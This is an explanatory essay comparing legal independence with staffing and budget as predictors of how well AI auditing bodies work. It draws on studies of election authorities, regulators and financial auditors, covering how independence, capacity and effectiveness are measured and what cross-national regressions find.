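# Legal independence versus staff and budget in bodies that audit AI systems

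## What independence and capacity mean for an auditing body

An auditing body examines someone else's work and reports whether it meets a standard. Company accounts, aircraft and food supplies have long had outside examiners, and a young field now tries to examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A legislature can strengthen an auditing body in two main ways. It can protect the body in law from the people it might displease, so that nobody can dismiss its head or cut off its funds over an unwelcome finding, or it can give the body more money and better staff. Which of the two better predicts whether the body does its job is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI, from election authorities (the bodies that run or supervise elections), other regulators and accountants.

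A good auditing body needs both legal independence and enough staff and budget. Whoever sets it up still has to decide which to secure first, because the two depend on different scarce resources, and whatever they put off may never come. Legal protection requires little money but a good deal of political will, since a minister has to give up the power to appoint, dismiss or overrule. Staff cost money every year. A charitable foundation can pay for engineers but cannot pass a statute, so the most it can do for independence is write conditions into a grant.

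Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the best. An audit of such a model, or of the company behind it, combines evaluation, which measures what the model does and how the company works, with verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by whether they examine the company's governance, its security, or the model itself, which testers probe with standard sets of questions and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Different bodies may develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. Auditors may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm or non-profit that the developer selects or pays,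 or an outsider with no such tie, such as a government institute, a state-appointed auditor, a university group or a civil-society organisation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditing in the full sense, with deep access to non-public information, had hardly begun by December 2025. Most evaluators, the outside bodies that mainly test models, had the same access as an ordinary user.

### Independence, capacity and effectiveness

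Formal independence is the protection from outside control that a law or contract gives a body. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists what to look for in a regulator's founding law: how long the head's term is, who appoints and can dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn the regulator's decisions, where its budget comes from, and who controls its staffing. Actual independence is how free the body is from outside control in practice.

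A regulator can be more or less independent in practice than the law suggests. Gilardi and Maggetti found that Germany's financial regulator was freer in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong statutory protection but little freedom in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, give some reasons for such differences. Drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers wide powers meant only for unexpected situations, so regulators there are freer day to day than the law implies. Elsewhere, politicians may habitually ignore rules that bind them. Hanretty and Koop also point out that the case for legal protection depends on a long chain in which the statute changes behaviour, the behaviour changes decisions, and the decisions change outcomes. The two pairs of researchers disagree about how strong even the first link is, between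 statute and behaviour.

An auditing body's independence from government is separate from its independence from the company it audits. The first means freedom from politicians and ministries, while the second depends on who selects the auditor, who pays it, and who can drop it. Studies of election authorities concern independence from government, because the party in power has the most to gain from a rigged count, whereas studies of hired auditors concern independence from the company. A result about one kind need not hold for the other, and a single arrangement can strengthen one while weakening the other. For example, a regulator funded by industry fees has less to fear from a finance minister, so the index that Gilardi and Maggetti describe scores the source of the budget as a matter of independence from politicians. But those fees also mean that the industry pays its own examiner, though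 a compulsory levy is much less worrying than a fee the firm can withhold. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, suspected a similar trade-off, in which an agency controlled by politicians should be freer of the firms because "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters" (quoted in Hanretty and Koop).

Capacity is the money, staff, skills and equipment a body has for its task. Stein and colleagues use "capacity" only for staff and funds, and call expertise "competence". The distinction matters because a body with a budget can hire staff sooner than it can hire experts. Access, meaning what an auditor may see and test, does not fit neatly under independence or capacity. Even a well-equipped auditor has nothing to test without it, and many evaluators have it only through the goodwill of the company they are examining.

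A body is effective to the extent that it achieves its purpose, which for an auditor means finding faults, reporting them truthfully and getting somebody to correct them. People who agree on this definition can still disagree about how effective auditors are. In American financial auditing, the chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, called a 46% rate of deficiencies in its inspections unacceptably high. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) looked instead at whether auditors' opinions had turned out to be right, and judged their accuracy "extraordinarily high". Both judgments can be right, because an auditor can skip required steps and still reach the right answer, particularly if most companies' books are sound to begin with.

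### The case for each

The argument for putting independence first is that an auditing body can be captured, meaning that it serves the people it should be checking. A captured auditor stays silent about the faults it finds. More money makes it better informed but no more useful, and its clean reports do harm because outsiders rely on them.

An auditor can lose its independence without outright corruption. *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes a mechanism that the accounting researcher DeAngelo proposed in 1981. Audit firms compete for a new client by bidding less than the first year's work will cost them. They expect to earn the money back in later years, when they know the client's books and the work goes faster. A client that threatens to leave therefore threatens profits the auditor has already paid for, which gives the client influence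 over what the auditor writes. DeAngelo thought size partly solved this problem, because a firm with many clients could lose all of them if a cover-up came out, and so has more reason to stay honest with each. Simunic and Stein were unconvinced by the scenario and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the learning effect on which it depends. The general worry has lasted, and Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments firm, as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

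An auditing body with too little money to find faults cannot report them, however well the law protects it, and nobody learns whether it would have been willing to. This problem is acute in AI because models change quickly and testing them takes specialist skill. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep that expertise at scale. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing, though they call their figures rough first approximations.

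Choosing an auditor already involves a trade-off between independence and capacity. Stein and colleagues observe that the auditors with the fewest ties to industry, such as public bodies and academics, may be slower and less efficient than private firms, while private firms do poor work when their interests are tied to the client's. A government therefore has to keep the auditor independent if it picks a private firm for its skill, or recruit skilled staff if it builds a public institute.

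### Fukuyama on autonomy and capacity

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) drew a similar distinction for government agencies in general. He thought researchers had spent too much effort measuring institutions that check power and too little measuring those that use it, and he proposed judging the latter by their capacity and bureaucratic autonomy. Capacity, for him, consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general mandates. For example, an office told only to procure a fighter aircraft has more autonomy than one that must also steer the contracts to particular congressional districts.

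Fukuyama drew the relation between autonomy and good government as an inverted U. An agency with no autonomy cannot use its judgement, while one with complete autonomy chooses its own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy depends on the agency's capacity. One would want to give well-trained professionals plenty of discretion, but constrain incompetent, self-dealing political appointees with rules. More autonomy therefore helps some agencies and harms others, and Fukuyama concluded that neither autonomy nor capacity is an adequate measure by itself.

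He added that higher capacity is always welcome but takes a long time to build, so a country that cannot raise it soon should adjust autonomy to suit the capacity it has. A legislature that wants quick results will also be inclined to change autonomy, because it can amend a statute in one session. It may well do so even where the auditing body's real problem is a shortage of staff.

Fukuyama's account fits auditors only loosely, though. His concept of autonomy concerns how detailed a body's orders are, while formal independence concerns what can happen to a body that gives offence. An auditor could have a narrow mandate (test these models against this standard twice a year) and a head whom nobody can dismiss. The downward slope of the curve is also less convincing for an auditor's independence from the company it examines. An auditor that is too distant may lose some knowledge of the business,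 but an incompetent auditor does not become safer when the company controls it. The curve is also a conjecture, which Fukuyama sketched with guesses at where a few countries might lie and did not fit to data. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) describes a common complaint among his critics that he concentrated on governments and ignored governance by private actors, which is a sizeable gap for a field with so many private auditors.

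### A three-step model

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to handle. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. A reported fault that nobody fixes does little good, so it makes sense to add one more step:

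chance that a fault is corrected = chance found × chance truthfully reported × chance acted on

The chance of a truthful report applies to faults the auditor has found, and the chance of action to faults it has reported.

A hypothetical auditor, honest but poorly funded, finds 30% of a company's serious faults and truthfully reports 90% of those, and the company acts on half the reports. The company therefore corrects 13.5% of its serious faults (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135). Doubling detection to 60% would double that share to 27%. Making the auditor perfectly honest would raise it only to 15%, a relative gain of about 11%, and no statute could improve that step further.

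Another hypothetical auditor is skilled but captive. It finds 60% of faults and truthfully reports a fifth of those, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. Doubling the share it reports truthfully to 0.4 would double the result to 0.12. Perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.10, presumably at enormous expense.

Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the product, but numbers closer to 1 have less room to rise. Improving a step that works 90% of the time can multiply the total by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, while improving one that works 20% of the time can multiply it by up to five. The better investment therefore depends on which step is weakest and how much each improvement costs. If raising detection from 0.3 to 0.33 costs as much as raising honesty from 0.5 to 1, honesty is the better place to start, even though detection is lower.

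The 0.5 at the end of the formula matters in both invented cases, because a company that acted on every report would double the total. Neither more staff nor a secure term of office directly raises that figure. It depends on whether the auditor, or somebody who reads its reports, has the power to impose a penalty or delay a release. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by false alarms.

Its serious flaw is that the steps are linked. Whoever controls the budget can affect both detection and honesty. A ministry that cuts a troublesome auditor's funds leaves it with fewer people to look for faults, and those who stay have learned that an unwelcome report can lead to cuts. Suppose, in a third invented case, that an auditor starts at 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and that a cut lowers detection from 0.6 to 0.4 and honesty from 0.8 to 0.5. The total falls to 0.10, whereas the loss of detection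 alone would have left it at 0.16.

Independence and capacity also overlap as concepts. Gilardi and Maggetti count the source of a regulator's budget towards its formal independence and the adequacy of that budget towards its actual independence from the regulated firms, so by their definition an underfunded regulator is less independent. Fukuyama values professional staff partly because their training gives them norms of service that they follow even when unobserved, which means that spending on capacity may also make an agency more honest. Even DeAngelo's two-part definition, which separates discovering a breach from reporting it, has this problem. Simunic and Stein complained that her account was vague about why an auditor with more to lose should be more likely to discover a breach, as opposed to reporting one. A plausible answer is that an auditor who expects to suppress bad news has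 little reason to look for it. If so, comparisons of well-funded and poorly funded auditors will partly reflect differences in independence, and comparisons of independent and captive auditors will partly reflect differences in how hard they look.

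## How independence, capacity and effectiveness are measured

The overlap between independence and capacity creates a practical problem for researchers who try to measure them. A study that compares the two needs a measure of each, plus a measure of how well the body works. Researchers have used statutes, budgets, websites and expert opinion, and the choice can determine whether independence or capacity appears to matter more.

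### Formal independence

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, sorts election authorities into three models. In the independent model, the authority is outside the executive branch, manages its own budget and answers to no ministry, although it may report to the legislature, the courts or the head of state. Canada, Costa Rica and South Africa use this model. In the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities run the elections, as in Denmark, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. France, Mali and Senegal use a mixed model, in which an independent body sets policy or supervises while government officials run the elections. *Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver?* (James and Garnett, 2023) reports that 63% of states use the independent model, 23% the governmental and 12% the mixed. The other 2% did not hold elections.

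The typology is quick to apply, but it groups very different bodies together. *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph 2021) describes a 2014 Canadian law that limited the election authority's power to investigate campaign irregularities and its head's freedom to speak in public about anything except voting procedures. Canada's authority still counts as independent. In Albania, constitutional amendments in 2008 moved the provisions on the central election commission out of the constitution and into the electoral code. *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit 2020) calls this probably the most important step in the commission's decline. IDEA's independent model covers bodies based on either a constitution or a statute, so a move from one to the other need not change how a commission is classified.

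Countries rarely change their model of electoral management. Joseph counted 17 changes worldwide between 2006 and 2021, and the recent ones were all towards the independent model. Researchers therefore have few chances to compare a country's elections before and after a reform, and mostly compare countries that also differ in other ways.

People who study regulators usually work with a finer instrument. In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published an index that turns the provisions of a regulator's founding law into numbers. Ruffing and Weinrich, in *Mapping the European administrative space*, adapt it to the 38 agencies of the European Union, by way of an earlier adaptation by Wonka and Rittberger. Their version has 24 items in five categories. Three items concern policy decisions, three concern management, and four concern general matters such as reports and evaluations. The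 agency's head and its management board have seven items each, and those on the head stay very close to Gilardi's. Coders give each item a value between 0 (no independence) and 1 (full independence), average the items within each category, and then average the categories:

independence score = (policy + management + general + head + board) ÷ 5

Kenya's Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission is a good test case because Cheeseman and Elklit describe its rules in some detail. Four of the seven items about an agency's head apply easily to the commission's chair, even though the commission is not an EU agency.

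| Item | Rule in Kenya | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Six years | 0.75 |
| Selection and appointment | President selects, parliament confirms | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | Only for malpractice | 1.00 |
| Reappointment | Not allowed | 1.00 |

A term of five to six years scores 0.75 on this scale, and only a longer term scores 1. Appointment scores 0 because the commission has no part in it. The four scores add up to 2.75, so their average is about 0.69.

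An average score can look respectable even when one protection scores zero. Averaging assumes that one protection can make up for the lack of another, and sometimes it can't. For example, a president who has picked a friendly chair may never want to dismiss them, in which case secure tenure protects the wrong person.

The weights are also odd, because all five categories count equally although they contain different numbers of items. An item in a short category therefore counts for more. Having an appeal board, one of the three items on policy decisions, is worth 1/3 × 1/5, or 0.067 of the total, while protecting the head from dismissal is worth 1/7 × 1/5, or 0.029. An agency whose head other institutions could dismiss at will might therefore score 0.97. Ruffing and Weinrich report that Hanretty and Koop criticised Gilardi's index on similar grounds in a separate 2012 paper, arguing that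 equal weights are arbitrary and that the rules on dismissal matter much more than the rules on appointment. Hanretty and Koop instead estimated the weights statistically, from how well each item distinguishes more independent agencies from less independent ones. Ruffing and Weinrich considered 38 agencies too few for that method.

Hanretty and Koop mainly objected that such indices confuse independence with power. In Wonka and Rittberger's index, a quarter of the total score depended on whether an agency could take binding decisions. Ruffing and Weinrich replaced this with an item on whether other EU institutions can interfere, but an agency still scores 1 on the new item if it can regulate without anyone's consent and 0 if it only supplies information. An auditor that publishes findings but has no power to punish would score 0, even if nobody could change its reports.

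The preliminary totals range from 0.30 for the EU's translation centre to 0.79 for the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. Half of the agencies score between 0.43 and 0.57. Two items from the shorter categories can change a total by nearly the width of that range, so an agency's exact rank in the middle of the list means little.

### Actual independence

Informal pressure, such as a telephone call from the president's office, does not appear in statutes, so researchers measure actual independence by asking people who follow the country's politics. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project puts the same questions to several experts and combines their answers with a statistical model. One question, answered on a graded scale, is whether the election authority has "autonomy from government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially" in national elections.

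The wording combines independence from government with impartiality in using that independence. Joseph points out that the two do not always go together. A commission that is independent of the president may still favour the opposition, and it is unclear how an expert should rate it.

Evidence from behaviour depends less on anyone's impression. If an agency's heads keep leaving soon after a new government takes office, before their terms end, the law that protects them probably has little effect. Cheeseman and Elklit include such signs in their framework for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad. Assessors check whether a change of government or a troubled election has ever led to changes at the electoral commission, and whether commissioners have lost their posts early for reasons other than misconduct or inability to do the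 job.

Turnover is easy to misread. Kenya dissolved its previous electoral commission after it mishandled the 2007 election, and the 2010 constitution established the present one. Counting departures would classify this as interference, although many Kenyans would presumably consider it a repair. It is at least as likely that low turnover will be mistaken for independence, because a head who never annoys the government has no reason to leave, so a captured agency can look stable. Where one party has governed for decades, there is no change of government to observe.

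The Westminster framework covers only commissions that are independent in law, so it cannot show whether they perform better than ministries. Its eleven indicators fall into three groups: the institution and its leaders, its decisions, and its finances. The assessor examines rules and practice separately. For security of tenure, for example, the assessor checks the legal grounds for removing a commissioner, and then whether any commissioner has been removed for another reason.

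Each group receives a 0, 1 or 2. A total of 5 or 6 makes a commission highly independent, 3 or 4 moderately independent, and anything lower not independent. Each mark covers both rules and practice, so the score doesn't show how far the two differ. A commission with excellent laws that politicians ignore could get the same 1 as a commission with poor laws and decent practice. Cheeseman and Elklit warn against relying on the total. They suggest treating a commission with a 0 in any group as not independent, even if its marks are 2, 2 and 0, which add up to moderately independent.

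Cheeseman and Elklit rate the leadership and finances of Kenya's electoral commission as moderately independent on paper, but the 2017 election cast doubt on that independence. The commission's acting communication and information officer was murdered a week before the vote. The Supreme Court annulled the result because of procedural errors, and a commissioner fled to the United States, alleging that colleagues aligned with the ruling party were blocking reform. Yet the court did not find that anyone had rigged the election, and a parallel count by domestic observers matched the official outcome. Cheeseman and Elklit cannot rule out that weak management and capacity caused the errors. They place the commission between moderately independent and not independent, probably closer to not independent.

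If two specialists with a detailed case from Kenya cannot tell political control from incompetence, expert ratings of independence in many other countries probably also reflect capacity to some extent.

### Capacity

Money and staff look easier to measure because they already come as numbers. Cheeseman and Elklit list the size of the budget, the size of the secretariat, the share of permanent employees, the ratio of staff to polling stations and the personal ability of the people in charge. V-Dem relies on experts here too, with a question about whether the authority has the staff and resources to run a national election. (The appendix to James and Garnett prints the autonomy question beside the capacity variable, apparently by mistake, since V-Dem has a separate code for each.)

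Raw budgets are a poor way to compare authorities across countries. If one authority spends $100 million on 50 million voters and another spends $30 million on 5 million, the first has the larger budget but spends only $2 a voter, compared with $6 for the second. But if wages and prices in the first country are a quarter of those in the second, the first authority's $2 buys what $8 would buy in the second country, which is more than the second authority spends per voter.

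Election bodies' tasks differ between countries as much as prices do. Kenya's commission runs the election, draws constituency boundaries, registers voters and plays a leading part in voter education. Under a mixed model, the independent body may only supervise, and the cost of the polling stations appears in a ministry's accounts. Under the governmental model, local councils may do much of the spending. An independent authority that carries the whole cost will appear to have more money than either, so legal independence could seem linked to larger budgets only because of how the spending is recorded. A large budget can also accompany a bad election, because a country that expects violence or fraud may spend more on guards and secure ballot papers.

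Comparing an authority with its own past removes many of the differences between authorities. James and Garnett cite earlier work by James in which changes in budgets were associated with performance. The comparison has to use periods at the same point in the electoral cycle, because spending jumps in an election year.

Staff counts depend on whether they include people on loan from government. After 1990, Nepal's government lent its election commission a chief officer and other staff, as the constitution provided. They added to the commission's capacity, but presumably some of them expected to return to government jobs. Pay may be a better indicator of skill than headcount, but only when compared with what the same people could earn elsewhere. A salary that attracts good election administrators might not attract machine-learning engineers. Cheeseman and Elklit treat the freedom to set one's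 own salary scale as a matter of independence, so an authority that uses this freedom to hire better people scores higher on both independence and capacity.

In a 2019 study, Garnett used the quality of an election authority's website as a proxy for its capacity. Websites are public, while budgets and staff lists may not be, and a useful site takes some skill and money to maintain. But a contractor can build a good website for an authority that cannot staff its polling stations, and a poor website may mean that the government prefers voters to know little. James and Garnett note that the measure predicted overall election quality. This is encouraging, but openness rather than capacity could explain the result.

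Some measures of capacity actually measure performance. Cheeseman and Elklit, for example, assess an electoral commission's capacity partly by whether it keeps to the electoral timetable and what share of eligible voters it registers. Both are part of the commission's job, so using them to predict whether it does that job is close to circular.

### Effectiveness

James and Garnett measure effectiveness with a survey called Perceptions of Electoral Integrity, in which experts assess particular elections. It contains 4,591 assessments of 480 elections in 169 countries between July 2012 and the end of 2021, or nine to ten experts per election. James and Garnett selected eight of its questions. They concern whether the election was well managed and lawful, whether information about voting was widely available, whether officials were fair, and whether the authorities were impartial, informed citizens,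 allowed public scrutiny and performed well. Each answer runs from 1 to 5, and a simple formula puts the sum on a scale from 0 to 1:

management score = (sum of the eight answers − 8) ÷ 32

An authority with a 4 on every question gets (32 − 8) ÷ 32, or 0.75. If experts lower their answers on fairness and impartiality from 4 to 2 and keep the rest at 4, the score drops to 0.625.

Those two questions are close to V-Dem's question on autonomy, which also mentions impartiality. An expert who believes that the government controls the authority will probably rate it lower on both autonomy and impartiality, even if voting ran smoothly. Some of the association between autonomy and this kind of effectiveness therefore comes from overlap between the questions. The questions on management and information also strengthen the association between capacity and effectiveness, but less directly, because a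 well-run election is an expected result of capacity, whereas impartiality is close to V-Dem's definition of autonomy.

The eight answers are also highly correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.96. This supports adding them up, but the same result would appear if experts formed a general opinion of an election and answered all eight questions to match it.

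Outcome measures don't rely on general impressions. For elections, the outcomes include annulled results, unrest, and whether parallel counts match the official one. For an auditor, the natural outcome is whether a serious fault turns up after a clean report. Such events are fairly rare and have causes other than the body's performance. Kenya's annulled election counts against its electoral commission, but it also reflects the Supreme Court's willingness to act. An equally flawed election would stand in a country whose court was less willing to intervene.

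The number of faults an auditor finds is not a good measure of its effectiveness unless the total number of faults is known. An auditor that reports ten of a company's hundred faults has done worse than one that reports four out of five, but the published record shows only that the first auditor reported more.

Researchers can also ask practitioners or fellow regulators to rank agencies. These peers understand the work, but they judge by what they see, such as reports, guidance and the staff they meet. A well-funded agency has more of all three, and outsiders rarely learn when an agency suppresses a finding. Peer rankings therefore probably favour capacity, whereas a rating like James and Garnett's, which includes explicit questions on fairness, gives more weight to independence.

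### Is the comparison fair to the law?

Budget control is hard to classify as either independence or capacity, because the legal and financial arrangements behind it also affect how many people a body can hire. Cheeseman and Elklit count the amount of money as capacity, but control over spending and payment on time as independence. IDEA includes budget control in its independent model, and Ruffing and Weinrich give full marks to an agency funded entirely by its own fees.

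Studies in this field usually use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Suppose a law guaranteeing an authority's budget lets it hire more investigators, which raises the share of fraud it detects by four percentage points, and also makes its staff bolder, which adds one point. The law's full effect is five points, but a regression that holds staff numbers constant attributes one point to the law and the other four to capacity. Leaving capacity out doesn't solve this, because a rich country may have both good laws and well-funded authorities, and the regression would then attribute the effect of wealth to the law.

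The same problem arises with actual independence. James and Garnett include IDEA's legal category and V-Dem's autonomy rating in the same regression. If good laws work mainly by making an authority freer in practice, the regression will attribute most of that effect to the autonomy rating and little to the legal category.

Knowing how an election went can also bias experts' ratings of the authority that ran it. James and Garnett assume that autonomy and capacity affect the quality of elections and not the reverse, because these traits develop slowly while the survey concerns particular elections. This is reasonable for the traits themselves but less so for the ratings, since a disputed election could lower an expert's opinion of the authority's autonomy, resources and performance all at once. Using different experts for each question helps only a little if they have all read the same news.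 A coder who reads a statute should reach the same answer whether the election went well or badly. The legal measure is therefore more trustworthy, but its correlation with performance may be weaker than that of expert ratings, which this bias can inflate.

The legal variable is also often cruder. In its simplest use, IDEA's typology classifies authorities only as independent or not. Suppose that authorities with strong legal protection truly score ten points higher on some measure of quality, but that a fifth of the authorities in each category belong in the other. The category averages will then differ by only six points. A graded capacity rating with less error would keep more of its true effect, so capacity could appear to matter more than law in a regression even if the two mattered equally.

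A fairer comparison would use a graded legal index, better weighted than current ones, and an equally detailed measure of capacity. Neither measure would come from people who already knew the election result. Until researchers make that comparison widely, a weak result for formal independence should lower confidence in it by less than the headline finding suggests, particularly where the legal measure is a single label.

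### Scoring independence and resources in AI regulation

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring an AI oversight body's "independence and authority" separately from its "resources and expertise". Evaluators consider everything a government has officially adopted on AI by a given date, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. They score each point from 1 (no provision) to 5 (comprehensive provision) and cite the text that supports the score.

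A body scores 3 for independence if the documents contain some safeguards, such as a reporting line, but leave its legal powers limited or unclear. A score of 5 requires strong structural or statutory guarantees and broad powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them. Evaluators choose the highest level whose whole description fits. This scoring repeats the old confusion of independence with power. A testing institute perfectly protected from ministers and companies but without enforcement powers cannot score 5 and might score only 3.

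A score of 4 for resources needs a dedicated source of funding or a significant budget, along with a requirement for technical, ethical and legal expertise. For a 5, the government must guarantee substantial long-term funds that nobody can divert to other uses, and plan how to recruit, keep and train staff. Such a guarantee is valuable largely because it stops a minister from cutting the money after an unwelcome report. Prabhakar and colleagues count it under resources, while Cheeseman and Elklit count protection of the budget from manipulation under independence. The same clause in a statute could therefore raise a regulator's capacity score in one study and its independence score in the other.

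Either score has little effect on a country's total. The five categories have equal weight. The category containing these scores has six criteria, and their criterion has four parts, so each part counts for 1/120 of the total (1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4). Raising independence from 1 to 5 adds about 0.03 to the total, which also runs from 1 to 5. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the separate results and the evidence behind them.

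Prabhakar and colleagues had not yet applied their framework to complete sets of national policies when they published it in August 2026. The framework scores only documents, so a regulator whose statute guarantees its funding would keep its score of 5 even if the treasury paid late. Cheeseman and Elklit's assessors would check whether the money arrived on time. Prabhakar and colleagues leave it to later studies to compare the scores with institutional budgets, enforcement records and incident data.

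## Cross-national studies of election authorities

Early cross-national studies of election authorities disagreed about whether legal independence helps. Researchers who studied Latin America found that elections went better under independent authorities, while those who studied the whole world found no improvement, or even worse elections. In the conference paper *Building Better Electoral Management?*, Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett suggested that a lack of detailed data on how authorities are organised might explain much of this disagreement. Later studies mostly agree that elections tend to be better where authorities have more actual independence and more capacity, and that an authority's legal category alone predicts very little, though it is less clear whether the law really has so little effect.

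### The Latin American evidence

Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo (2009) examined 104 presidential elections held in 19 countries between 1980 and April 2003. Their article, *La importancia de la gobernanza electoral y la calidad de las elecciones*, is the Spanish version of one published in English in 2008. They used reports from observers and the media to grade each election as acceptable, flawed or unacceptable. Acceptable elections were broadly fair and technically sound. Flawed elections had serious problems that did not change who became president. In unacceptable elections, the problems were bad enough to keep the result from reflecting what voters wanted.

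In the model, an otherwise average election had a 48% chance of being acceptable if one party dominated the election authority, 85% if several parties balanced each other on it, and 98% if its members were independent of the parties. Most of the improvement therefore came from ending one party's control, which a country can do without making the members independent.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The model estimates that an independent authority added 3.83 to the log odds of an acceptable election (the logarithm of the chance that an election is acceptable divided by the chance that it isn't), with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 1.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 6.7. Starting from 48%, the lower end gives a 71% chance of an acceptable election and the upper end more than 99%. Independent authorities very probably helped,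 but the true increase in that chance could be half the estimate.

Hartlyn and colleagues' measure of independence covered more than legal protection. They considered who appointed the members and how independent those members seemed when they took office, and the top category was for professionals chosen on merit. That category therefore partly reflects actual independence and skill. The model has no separate measure of budget or staff, so we cannot tell from the result whether law matters more than capacity.

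Hartlyn and colleagues also built a purely legal index. An authority scored higher if more institutions took part in appointing its members, or if the members' terms outlasted those of the politicians who chose them. Peru had the highest score, 10, while Paraguay, Ecuador and the Dominican Republic each held at least one election under an authority that scored 1. Although their study is the most favourable to independent authorities, they concluded from this index that formal independence improves elections only where the rules are also respected.

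### Why the worldwide results differ

James and Garnett review the studies that found no benefit from formal independence. Sarah Birch reported a negative relationship between formal independence and election quality in *Electoral Malpractice* (2011), and Pippa Norris found no significant effect in *Why Elections Fail* (2015). However, Norris found that across 65 countries, election authorities performed better where the wider bureaucracy was impartial and professional.

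These results may differ because legal independence works in some places and not in others. As James and Garnett summarise it, Van Ham and Lindberg's *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015) showed that the effect differs between new and established democracies, and between countries with high and low quality of government.

In an established democracy, the interior ministry may already run clean elections, so moving the job to a commission gains little. That suggests the law should matter most where people have good reason to distrust the ministry. But officials in such countries may also ignore the law, in which case a statute would not protect the commission. If both points are right, legal independence should help most in countries whose governments would like to interfere but usually obey written rules. Parts of Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s plausibly fit that description. A worldwide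 average would hide the benefit by mixing these countries with many where the law is either unnecessary or ineffective.

### A larger worldwide test

Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play?*, analysed 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012 in 156 electoral regimes (nearly all present-day countries). Their measure of electoral integrity averages expert ratings of vote buying, intimidation by the government, violence, and other irregularities such as ballot stuffing. It runs from 0 to 4, with higher scores for cleaner elections. They left out ratings of the election authority's autonomy to avoid using autonomy to predict itself.

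Formal independence had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Actual independence had a large effect, with a move from the lowest to the highest rating associated with 1.3 more points of integrity, about a third of the scale. Birch and Van Ham also found that capacity was associated with cleaner elections after they controlled for actual independence, but they included capacity as a control variable and did not set out to rank the two.

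The estimate of 1.3 comes from a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares elections within the same country. Anything that stays the same in a country throughout the period, such as its colonial history, therefore cannot produce the result. This is a strength because countries differ in more ways than control variables can cover.

Birch and Van Ham had only one legal classification for each country, from 2006, so they could not study changes in formal independence within a country. They instead tested it in a different statistical model that also relied on comparisons between countries, and they grouped governmental and mixed election authorities into one category. Their evidence that actual independence matters is therefore stronger than their evidence that formal independence does not.

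### When courts and journalists do the checking

Birch and Van Ham focused on what happens when an election authority fails. Of the elections in which experts doubted the authority's autonomy, they still judged 35% to be free and fair. Independent courts, free media and an active civil society seem to have made up for some of the damage.

In Madagascar, the election authority's rating stayed below 1.3 out of 4 from 1990 to 2009, yet all seven elections that Birch and Van Ham list scored above 2 for integrity. Birch and Van Ham credit much of this to the media, including private radio stations that the opposition used from 1991 onwards. In the Gambia, the president chose the electoral commission's members. Before by-elections in 2005, the commission decided to accept voters who had valid cards but were missing from the main register. Opposition leaders sued, and the High Court stopped the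 practice the day before the vote because it could make fraud easier.

Across the whole sample, courts and civil society were most strongly associated with clean elections where the election authority was least independent. This association became insignificant at about 2 on the four-point autonomy scale, while the one for free media lasted until about 3. The result for civil society is the least certain, since it disappeared when Birch and Van Ham measured civil society with different data. Courts had to be fully independent to compensate for a weak authority, whereas partly free media still helped.

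An election authority's independence matters less in countries with good courts and newspapers, which can overrule or expose a captured authority. An average over many countries includes such places, so it probably understates how much independence matters where nobody else is checking the authority.

### The closest comparison of independence and capacity

James and Garnett come closest to directly comparing the effects of legal independence and capacity. For 156 countries, they used legal category, actual independence and capacity in the same regression to predict how well the authorities managed elections between 2012 and 2021. They also controlled for wealth, democracy, government effectiveness, corruption and political polarisation. Each coefficient is the difference in the 0–1 management score associated with one more point on a factor, or with belonging to a category, holding everything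 else in the model equal.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual independence | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Capacity | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Independent legal model, compared with governmental | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mixed legal model, compared with governmental | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Actual independence and capacity both clearly predict better management, but the gap between their coefficients is too small to conclude that independence matters more. The coefficients differ by 0.01, and if their errors are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 0.014 (the square root of 0.01² + 0.01²). The gap is therefore about 0.7 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two to call a difference significant. Rounding adds more doubt, because coefficients printed as 0.06 and 0.05 could differ by almost nothing or by almost 0.02. If countries with independent authorities also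 tend to have capable ones, as seems likely, the regression will separate their effects poorly, and the real uncertainty is larger still.

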